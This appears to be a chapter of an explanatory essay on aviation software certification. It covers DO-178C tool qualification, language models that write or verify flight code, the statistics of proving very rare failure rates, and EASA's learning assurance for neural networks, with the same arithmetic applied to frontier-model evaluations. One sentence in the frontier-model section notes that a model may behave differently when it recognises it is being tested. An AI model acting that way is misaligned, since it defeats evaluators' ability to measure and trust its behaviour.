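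*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined that result. Retraining the network on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found, even when the coverage method was restricted to the kinds of image change that gradients can handle. A search guided by coverage is therefore worth running, because it may turn up defects that other defences leave in place. But this does not show that a network with 95% neuron coverage is safer than one with 80%, and an aviation authority would need evidence of that before it could set a coverage target.

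### When a tool needs its own approval

Developers use software tools to write and check software, and a faulty tool can undermine the evidence. DO-178C therefore requires a developer to qualify any tool that replaces or reduces a process in the standard, unless someone verifies the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do this and sets objectives for how the tool's makers specify, develop and verify the tool.

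The amount of work depends on the harm the tool could do and on the level of the aircraft software. There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems gives them as follows:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team has also dropped other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
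| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates code from a diagram falls in the top row. A program that measures structural coverage normally falls in the bottom row, since its worst error is reporting an untested line as tested. Makers of commercial checking tools often sell a kit containing their share of the qualification evidence, but the kit may not cover every feature.

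*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) points out that compilers could also introduce errors. Instead of trusting the compiler, a team can test the machine code it produces. At level A, the team also examines any code the compiler added. This precedent is useful for language models, which can write aircraft software but would be very hard to qualify.

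### Language models that write or check aircraft code

A language model that writes level A code could put an error into the aircraft's software, so it would have to be qualified at TQL-1 before its output could be used unchecked. Its developer would have to show that its design follows from its requirements, but its weights can't be traced to requirements any better than the runway finder's can. Qualification is also meant to ensure repeatable results, but a language model may answer the same request differently each time, and its provider may replace it during the project.

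The alternative is to leave the model unqualified and check everything it produces. EASA (2026) endorsed this principle in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It said that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, but that an organisation relying on an unverified output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. The paper covers AI tools used by organisations that hold aviation approvals and does not specifically mention airborne code, but its principle is consistent with what DO-178C already requires for such code.

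Outside aviation, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's slides *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

Full verification limits how much effort a language model can save. If coding is 5% of the effort, a model that wrote perfect code instantly would save about 5%, because the reviews and tests would remain. The larger savings are in verification, but using the same model to write and check the code weakens independence. A model that misread "below 200 feet" while writing the code could misread it again while writing the test. A second copy of the model would offer little protection, just as a second copy of a program does not protect against a design error. A model from another company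 might make different mistakes, but the team would need evidence of that, since companies train their models on much of the same material.

Compliance with a coding standard is part of the evidence required from level C up, and existing ordinary programs can check much of it automatically. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) compares how well code from several models complies with one such standard, MISRA C++, which restricts how C++ is used in critical systems. But code that follows every rule in the standard can still behave incorrectly, for example by commanding a go-around at the wrong height.

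A mathematical proof can show more. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025), a language model annotates existing programs with precise statements of what the code assumes and guarantees. A separate tool, GNATprove, then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. If the model writes a false guarantee, the proof should fail, so the team relies on the prover rather than the language model. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) also aims to bring formal verification to safety-critical code written by AI.

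The prover cannot check whether an annotation expresses what the engineers wanted, and this matters most when a language model translates the requirements into annotations. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0, both since superseded, requirements in ordinary English together with the matching C code. Some of the code was flight software, including a monitor that compares three redundant signals. The models wrote assertions, which are statements that must hold when the program runs, and a tool called ESBMC checked the code against them. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B could not do any of the tasks.

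For the go-around requirement, a model might write an assertion that the program must command a go-around whenever the positions disagree below 200 feet. The proof would succeed for the correct code, but also for a program that ignores the lost beam, so someone still has to compare the assertion with the requirement.

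## What testing can show about very rare failures

Rapita Systems and others print failure rates beside the levels, such as one in a billion flight hours for level A and one in 10 million for level B. These rates are targets for failure conditions. Nobody has measured such rates for software, and the level A rate couldn't be measured in a reasonable time.

### Where one in a billion comes from

A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance explains as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2011) derives a figure from this definition in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The calculation assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could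 destroy the aircraft. To keep the expected number of such events over the life of the fleet to about one, each condition can occur only about once in a billion hours.

When engineers check a system against this target, they include no number for its software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the FAA's requirement excluded software faults. It also quotes the reason DO-178A gave in 1985 for setting no numerical targets for software errors: "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C still offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, and it gives nearly the same reason. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces the passage.

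### The limit on testing

Suppose a program fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. The true rate could still be higher, but a program with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure.

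The same rule applies to hours of continuous running. To show that the failure rate is at most one in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one test rig or 340 years on a thousand rigs. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the team then repairs the program, strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

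Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a tester should believe after a program runs without failing. A tester who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The tester can conclude from the same run that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if they gave it nearly that chance before the test (46% in Littlewood and Strigini's example).

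### Attempts to get round the limit

The other well-known paper of 1993 came from NASA. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined several methods that were supposed to need less testing.

One method is to run a program until it fails, fix the fault, repeat, and use a statistical model to project how reliable the program will be after further fixes. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the reliability an aircraft would need and found that the team would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix takes longer and improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from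 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another method is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, the failures are independent, and the program runs once a second, at least two versions will fail on the same run about once in 100 million hours. That is close to the target, and testers could measure each version's failure rate in a few weeks. But if the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%.

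Knight and Leveson tested independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one team gets an input wrong, another team is more likely to get it wrong too. Testing the specific versions used on an aircraft also can't show that they fail together rarely enough. If they failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, though the true rate would be a hundred times too high. The evidence therefore gives little support for lowering a software level because two teams wrote the code.

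A manufacturer might instead cite its record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced n systems, all of them reliable enough. If we start with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system won't be. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that somebody has established that all ten were successes. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long clean test helps, but still falls far short of showing the required reliability.

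Speeding up the tests works for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure at the required rate within about 16 months. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so faster tests would save little time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Cheap computing has probably made such cases more common. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once simulated testing is extensive enough, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are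 correct.

### Confidence that there are no faults

If testing can't establish the failure rate, it is puzzling that level A should justify more trust than level C. Level A's extra objectives only add evidence that the software is correct, and as Rushby observes, it isn't obvious why more of that evidence should mean fewer failures per hour.

The best available answer is that careful development supports a different claim, that the software has no relevant faults at all. Rushby and the statistician Bev Littlewood call such software perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A program can be correct, in that it does what its requirements state, without being perfect, because a perfect program does what the requirements should have stated. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX, for example, appears to have been correct but was not perfect.

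Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can put a probability on it. The chance of failure is then at most:

(probability that the software is imperfect) × (probability that it fails, if imperfect)

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software has faults and test heavily to reduce the probability that it fails as a result, typically to one failure in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that software with faults will fail, and rely on development assurance to reduce the probability that it has any.

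Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. A 90% probability that the software is perfect would also give the fleet a 90% chance of never having one, and an assessor might reach that probability from evidence that people can collect. The two claims are not equivalent, though, because imperfect software might fail in its first week, which is very unlikely at a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

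The possibility of perfection also supports part of the case for using two programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complicated program backed up by one simple enough that it might be perfect. Two ordinary failure rates cannot safely be multiplied, because a hard input may make both programs fail. But perfection doesn't vary from one input to the next, so an assessor who knows the first program's failure rate and the second's probability of imperfection can multiply them. If the first program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, the second has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and mistakes common to both, such as a misunderstood requirement, add 1 in 100,000, the system fails on about 2 in 100,000 demands.

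The weak point is the source of the probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed program, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that good practice is evidence of perfection rather than of a particular failure rate, but they find little hard evidence of how well the practices work. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such figures, an assessor can only judge a method by its record, and ten successes still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the method will fail next time.

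Rushby tries to work backwards from in-service incidents, which suggest to him that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If extensive testing of whole aircraft has already ruled out faults that would show up more than once in 1,000 hours, level A may reduce the probability of imperfection to only about 1 in 10,000. Even that looks optimistic, because if only one level A program in 10,000 had a relevant fault, several known faults would imply that the industry had certified tens of thousands of such programs, unless most of the faults were in software at lower levels.

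The argument also can't be used for most learned components. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict it to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". If a network that finds runways misses 1 in 500 of them in testing, its probability of perfection is zero, and all that remains is to estimate how often it fails.

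### What experience shows

Rushby reports that, up to 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. This record is remarkable, but it can't confirm the target. If an aircraft type has flown 100 million hours without a crash caused by software, the bound is 3 in 100 million, which is thirty times the target. There had also been near misses, and one accident with serious injuries in 2008, when an Airbus A330 got into difficulty near Learmonth, Australia, because its software didn't properly filter out false spikes in the readings of the angle at which the wing met the air.

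In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not send anything, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The aircraft landed safely at Amsterdam.

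The designers had specified the wrong test of health, and the software followed it. According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The later 737 MAX accidents fit the same pattern. DO-178C therefore seems good at making code match its requirements, but the extra checks on code at level A would have done little to prevent the failures that have happened.

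Little evidence compares the levels directly, because manufacturers rarely publish their defect data. The best-known comparison is Andy German's 2003 account of static analysis, which examines code without running it, on software that included the certified code of the C-130J military transport. Anomalies remained after certification, and their frequency did not differ significantly between level A and level B. This counts against the expectation, implied by the rates in the tables, that level A code is a hundred times more reliable than level B code. But most anomalies have no effect on safety, and by Rushby's count, level A added only one objective to level B's in the edition then in force. The result also doesn't show whether either level is better than level D.

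Rushby suggests other reasons for the good record: the industry investigates every accident, changes its designs slowly and depends on a few companies with long experience. If these factors account for much of the safety, another industry would benefit less from adopting the objectives alone.

### The same arithmetic for a frontier model

A frontier model makes mistakes too often for anyone to claim perfection, so its developer has to rely on the statistical argument. Suppose the developer tests for one serious failure, such as recommending a fatal dose of a medicine, and finds none in 10,000 evaluations. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound allows up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer can't establish that from these evaluations.

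To bound the failures at one a day, the developer would need three billion evaluations without a failure. Running that many tests is more feasible for a model than for an aircraft, because thousands of copies of the model can run in parallel. Marking the answers is harder, since human reviewers spending a minute on each would need about 25,000 working years. An automatic marker that misses half of all failures at random only doubles the bound. But a marker that lacks the fatal dose of a particular drug will miss every failure involving that dose, so the evaluations put no bound on those failures.

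The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the developer draws them at random from the inputs the model will receive in use. If the 10,000 evaluations are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, they may be worth little more than 100 independent trials, which gives a bound of 3%. Evaluations that contain only short questions would also miss failures in long tasks in which the model operates other software. If such tasks make up one use in 100 and the model fails in 1% of them, there will be 100,000 of these failures a day.

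Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs in 1993. An operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. An automatic landing system has a describable environment, with known runways, speeds and weather, but a frontier model's users keep finding new uses for it. Some choose inputs to make it fail, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

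Developers' published safety evaluations mostly don't give an upper limit on how often a model will fail in use. They typically report the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model refused, or whether it managed to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators often choose difficult cases, which helps them find faults but makes the percentage hard to convert into a rate for ordinary use. In tests of dangerous abilities, one success shows that the model can do the task, but 100 failed attempts still leave open a chance of success of up to about 3% per attempt. If the chance were 3%, someone who tried another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

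## Learning assurance, the European process for trained components

The runway finder on the invented airliner has no low-level requirements that explain its weights, and it misses some runways. EASA's process for learned components like this one is learning assurance, a form of development assurance that concentrates on the data, the training, and the evidence that the network works on new inputs.

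EASA described the process in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper defines learning assurance as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and show enough generalisation (the ability to perform well on new inputs) and robustness (the ability to keep doing so in all foreseeable conditions).

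Specifying a performance level departs from DO-178C. If an ordinary program fails a test written from its requirements, the team has found a fault and fixes it. A network can get some images wrong and still comply, as long as its error rate stays within the limit in its requirements. Someone therefore has to choose that limit, and the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate the remaining errors.

### Guidance and proposed rules

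The concept paper already affects approvals, although it is not law. EASA said in its second AI roadmap, of May 2023, that it was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements that an authority sets for a feature the existing standards don't cover. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework because the standards for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

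EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them as technology-neutral requirements for all aviation sectors. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

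In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or act under their supervision. Issue 3 adds systems that act while the person is at a distance or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Issue 3 seems to keep the core of learning assurance. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, finds the same W-shaped process, use of an operational design domain and two kinds of explainability as in Issue 2.

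### Why the V becomes a W

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side goes down from aircraft requirements to system requirements, then to software requirements and code. The right side goes back up through tests of the code, the system and the whole aircraft.

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine learning for aircraft, adapted this diagram in a 2020 project called CoDANN, short for Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), the report of a follow-up project, reproduces the resulting W. For the runway finder, the steps would go roughly like this:

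1. System engineers give the learned component its requirements.
2. The team collects and prepares the data.
3. It chooses the network's layout and the training method.
4. It trains the network.
5. It verifies the trained model on the computers used for development. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. It converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft.
7. It verifies the converted model, called the inference model, and integrates it with the surrounding software.
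8. People independent of the original work check the data and the learning.
9. The team tests the component against its requirements, and then tests the system.

The W has two low points because the team builds the model twice, first by training it and then by converting it for the aircraft. Either step can introduce errors. If the team tested only the converted model, it could find that the runway finder was inaccurate but might not know which step caused the error.

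The camera, the displays and the ordinary software still follow their own V at the same time. EASA also expects the team to repeat parts of the W, since the team may need to go back for more images after a poor result at step 5. The diagram shows what has to be finished before approval, but a real project will do the work in a much less tidy order.

### The operational design domain

The system in the CoDANN landing study estimates the likelihood that a camera image shows a runway and the positions of the runway's four corners. The invented airliner's runway finder can work the same way. It must locate the centreline to within 10 metres whenever the runway is visible, so the team now has to define "visible".

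It does this with an operational design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. EASA derives it from the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system. With invented figures, the two might look like this:

| Condition | Whole landing system | Runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | Up to 5 km | 0.3 to 3 km |
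| Light | Day and night | Day only |
| Visibility | At least 3 km | At least 5 km |
| Bank angle | Up to 10 degrees | Up to 15 degrees |
| Blur from vibration | Not specified | Up to 2 pixels |

The network's range is narrower than the system's where the network does not perform well enough, such as at night, and the system then has to work without it. The network's range for bank angle is wider because training on steeper angles may make it more accurate at ordinary ones. EASA allows this in exceptional cases. Blur appears only in the last column because it matters to a camera and its network but not to the description of a flight. Ranges can also depend on each other. For example, the team might limit the distance to 1.5 km when the sun is low behind the runway.

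A team whose network fails at 3 km can retrain it or reduce the declared distance to 2 km. Reducing the distance is legitimate because the team then claims less for the network. But the aircraft will be outside the network's domain more often, so the component's requirements must also cover checking whether the aircraft is still inside that domain, detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data.

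According to mefby, the proposed Issue 3 calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can establish whether a wrong answer came in conditions the team had declared and tested, but this is a much weaker link than the one in DO-178C. A 500-by-400-pixel color image contains 600,000 numbers, and the ODD describes it with perhaps a dozen. A freshly surfaced taxiway beside a faded runway could fool the network even when every listed condition is well within range.

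EASA recognises part of this problem. It says that some parameters for computer vision will need a definition based on meaning rather than a numerical range, and it expects industry standards to supply the parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, says that developers have no further guidance on defining the domains, and proposes a table-based language for describing them. The industry standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was due for publication at the end of 2026, according to ELISA.

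### Collecting, labelling and splitting the data

EASA asks for data that are relevant to the intended use, accurate enough and of known origin, and for rules on how people label them. The team must also be able to trace the data through every stage of processing. If it discovers that one camera was out of alignment in March, it can find every image from that camera and every training set that includes any of them.

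Inaccurate labels can limit the network's accuracy. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees and the software shrinks each image to 500 pixels wide. At 3 km, one pixel near the middle of the image spans almost 7 metres. If the people labelling the images consistently place the runway two pixels too far to the left, they teach the network an error of nearly 14 metres, when the requirement allows 10. Testing may not reveal the error if the same people labelled the test images in the same way, because the network's outputs will match their labels and score well.

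The team then divides the data into a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to compare versions of the network, and a test set to measure the final one. Suppose the team has 2,000 recorded approaches to 40 airports, with 60 images from each approach, or 120,000 images. If it divided the images at random, nearly every test image would closely resemble a training image taken a second earlier on the same approach. The network could then do well on the test by memorising particular runways.

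A better method is to assign whole airports to each set, so that the test measures how well the network performs at airports it was not trained on. Holding back six airports and 300 approaches gives a test set of 18,000 images.

### Completeness and representativeness

Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD. They are representative if conditions appear in about the same proportions as in service. A dataset in which 1,000 of 2,000 approaches are snowy may cover snow thoroughly, but it doesn't represent an airline that lands in snow once in a hundred flights.

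The difference can change the result a great deal. Suppose the network misses the runway in 4% of snowy images and 0.2% of the others. On a test set that is half snow, it misses 2.1%. In service, with snow on 1% of approaches, it would miss about 0.24%. The team can calculate the in-service figure from the test results if it knows how often each condition occurs in service and weights the results accordingly. It should still report snow separately, because the 0.24% average doesn't show that the network misses the runway twenty times as often in snow as in other conditions.

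Completeness is harder to achieve because conditions combine. If the ODD has six parameters and the team divides each into five ranges, there are 15,625 combinations, far more than the team's 2,000 approaches could cover. The team could instead cover all 375 pairs of ranges from different parameters. That is practical, but it could miss an error that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the image is blurred.

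EASA asks the team to pay particular attention to edge cases, where one condition is at its limit, and corner cases, where several are. The team also has to identify corner cases that cannot occur, so that it doesn't waste time looking for them. It has to find outliers, such as a night-time image in a daylight set, and inliers, which are wrong values that look normal. For example, if a distance is recorded as 2 km when the aircraft was at 1 km, a range check would not catch the error because both values are allowed.

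All this depends on the team identifying the right parameters. A team that never recorded the colour of the runway surface can't know whether pale concrete is under-represented. It can search for clusters of images on which the network does badly and look for what they have in common, but this finds gaps only where the team has some images.

### Training and conversion

During training, the team has to balance two kinds of error, bias and variance. A network with high bias is too simple for the task and might treat every long grey strip as a runway. A network with high variance is too sensitive to its particular training images. It might have learned the hangars at each airport, for example, and would then do very well in training and badly at a new airport. A large gap between the training and validation results is the usual sign of high variance.

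Once the trained model passes its verification, the team converts it for the aircraft's computer. Development computers commonly store each weight as a 32-bit number, and a smaller computer may use 8 bits to save memory and time. If the 8-bit version covers the range from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/127, a weight of 0.0372 becomes 0.0394, the nearest available value, which is a change of about 6%. Millions of such changes may largely cancel out, or they may move a runway corner by a pixel, which at 3 km would use up most of the 10 metres.

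The team cannot assume that its earlier results will hold on the aircraft. It has to verify the converted model on the flight hardware, compare its outputs with those of the original, and check that it produces them in time. An independent reviewer then rechecks the data and the learning process. The reviewer might find, for instance, that the same airport appears in two different data sets, once under its old name and once under its new one.

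The team has to test robustness separately. They can take an image the network handles correctly, make it slightly brighter or more blurred, and measure how far the estimated centreline moves. If a barely visible change moves the estimate by 30 metres, the network is not robust around that image, even if its original answer was perfect. These tests only sample the possible changes, but a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range of them.

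EASA's guidance does not settle how much of this evidence is enough. In Issue 2, EASA said it would draw on other work to complete its suggested ways of meeting the objectives, in particular the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), funded by the EU's research programme. According to EASA, MLEAP addressed practical methods and tools for generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models. These parts of learning assurance have no close equivalent in DO-178C, which helps explain why regulators had to commission research on them. An applicant still has to justify its own thresholds, such as how many snowy approaches are enough.

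### From test error to error in service

The purpose of all this testing is to say something about flights that have not happened yet. Statisticians do this with a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error rate in service based on the error rate measured on data. One of the simplest, which follows from a result called Hoeffding's inequality, is:

E ≤ Ê + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

- **E** is the error rate in service, on inputs that occur with the same frequencies as in the test.
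- **Ê** is the error rate measured on the data.
- **n** is the number of independent examples.
- **δ** is the chance of drawing such a lucky set of examples that the bound is wrong. For 95% confidence, it is 0.05.
- **M** is the number of candidate models from which the team chose, using those same examples.

Suppose the finished runway finder gets 36 of the 18,000 test images wrong, so Ê is 0.2%. The team finalized the model before opening the test set, so M is 1 and ln M is zero. The square root is then 0.9 percentage points, so the error rate in service is at most about 1.1%.

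If the team had instead tried 20 versions on the test set and kept the best, M would be 20 and the bound would rise to 1.5%. The bound is higher because the chosen version may have done well partly by luck, so a team should use its test set as late and as rarely as possible.

The number of independent examples makes a much bigger difference. Images from one approach resemble each other, so it may be safer to count approaches, which makes n 300 and the bound 7.3%. If the errors depend mainly on the airport, n is only 6 and the bound is about 50%. All three bounds come from the same 18,000 images and the same 36 mistakes. An applicant who reports only the lowest is assuming that the images are independent, and the regulator should question that assumption.

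This formula is pessimistic when errors are rare. For 36 errors in 18,000 independent images, an exact calculation gives a bound of about 0.26% instead of 1.1%. The exact calculation still doesn't account for the lack of independence between images.

### Why large networks defeat the theory

The same formula can also bound the error in service from the training results, without a test set, but M becomes enormous because training in effect chooses among all the networks that the weights could describe. For a modest network with a million weights of 8 bits each, M is 2 to the power of 8 million. Even if the 84,000 images from 28 training airports were independent, the formula would add about 575 percentage points to the training error. The bound is therefore worthless, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the addition to one percentage point would take about 28 billion independent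 images.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst network in the collection. Many of those networks would memorise the training images and guess at anything new. Training on real images with sensible labels does not usually produce such a network, but the formula does not account for that. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that depend on the particular trained network, for example on how little its answers change when its weights are disturbed. For large networks, even these bounds are usually well above the error measured on a test set.

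A fresh test set is therefore the more practical route, though it has the same limits as any statistical test. EASA acknowledges that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives are not yet available for the most critical software. It says methods are even less mature for some objectives in unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, and gives generalisation bounds as an example. This is partly why EASA limits how critical a learned component may be.

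A safety engineer needs to know how often a mistake lasts long enough to mislead the aircraft, and even a reliable error rate per image doesn't measure that. At ten images a second, a one-minute approach produces 600 images, so a network that is wrong once in 500 images makes about one mistake per approach. A filter can ignore isolated mistakes by comparing successive images. But a reflection that confuses the network in one image will probably still be there in the next, so three mistakes in a row are likely to be more common than the one in 125 million sequences expected if mistakes were independent. Each approach therefore counts as one trial, and if no lasting mistake occurs in the 300 test approaches, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% per approach.

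### Explanations for different people

EASA also requires explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The definition does not specify the information because it depends on who needs it.

**Operational explainability** is for the people who use the system in flight or in air traffic control. A pilot at 500 feet has perhaps a second to decide whether to trust the guidance. The display could draw the estimated runway outline over the camera image, so the pilot would see at once if the outline lay across a motorway. A list of the most active neurons, though accurate, would not help the pilot decide.

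**Development and post-operation explainability** is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They have more time and want more detail, including how inputs relate to outputs, whether the data contains undesirable bias, and which kinds of input the model performs poorly on. An engineer might use a map of the pixels that most influenced an answer. If the map highlights the hangars instead of the runway edges, the network may have learned to rely on the hangars, and the engineer can test this with images that have the hangars removed.

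The runway outline is probably more useful for safety than the pixel map because it helps the pilot check the network's answer, but it doesn't show how the network reached that answer. The pixel map comes closer to an explanation, but it describes only one image at a time. It may look sensible on a hundred images while the network relies on something else on the next. Neither replaces the missing low-level requirements.

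EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, so its framework includes a separate part on reducing the remaining risk by other means. The framework also asks for recordings of the system in operation, to be used for monitoring performance and investigating accidents. If the runway finder led an aircraft towards a taxiway, investigators could run the recorded images through the same version of the network to see whether it repeated the mistake. They could also check whether the conditions were inside the declared ODD. If they were, the developers would have to find out why their tests had missed the problem and whether the ODD needed another parameter.

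## The limits regulators set on learned software

EASA does not yet accept learned components in the most critical roles. Under the starting position quoted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a learned component may not include any item at level A or B, and developers must train it offline on labelled examples. By itself, such a component should cause nothing worse than a major failure condition. In the paper, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, attribute the limit to a lack of operational experience and of accepted ways to assure learned software.

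EASA also will not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system. The level of the invented airliner's runway finder depends largely on its job. If it only draws an outline that pilots can compare with the view through the windscreen, a wrong outline might be a minor or major failure, and the component could be approved at level D or C. If it steers the aircraft close to the ground, a wrong answer is catastrophic. The designers might still lower the network to level C by pairing it with an independent level A check, as they did with the landing computer. EASA's wording seems to allow this, but an applicant would need EASA's agreement before relying on it.

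### The industry standard is still a draft

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented the FAA with a draft of ARP6983/ED-324, the industry standard for learned components. It has the same cap of level C, or the equivalent levels for air traffic control software. It covers only supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It does not cover information security or human factors.

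The committee described the cap as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". A method that few projects have used may contain mistakes, and at level C those mistakes are less likely to cause deaths. The ban on learning in service ensures that the network on the aircraft is the one the team tested. If the runway finder adjusted its weights after every landing, the team's test results would no longer apply to the network used on the second flight.

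Supervised learning is easier to check because the team can compare each output with a known answer. In reinforcement learning, the team has only a reward signal, and there may be no single right action to compare with. A frontier model would fall outside the draft's scope for this reason alone, since developers usually train such models partly by reinforcement learning.

The draft leaves out human factors, which is a significant gap. It takes the classification as its starting point, but a level C classification often depends on the crew noticing a fault and responding in time. If the safety engineers misjudge the crew, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, a component could meet every objective at level C and still cause a crash.

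The standard, ED-324, was still unpublished in October 2026. The committee's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

EUROCAE plans separate reports on human factors and security for the same date, and one on reinforcement learning for June 2027, so the first issue will almost certainly leave those subjects out. The cap will probably remain, because Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, in which regulators take part, had not agreed on any guidance for level A or B.

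### Authority and criticality are separate scales

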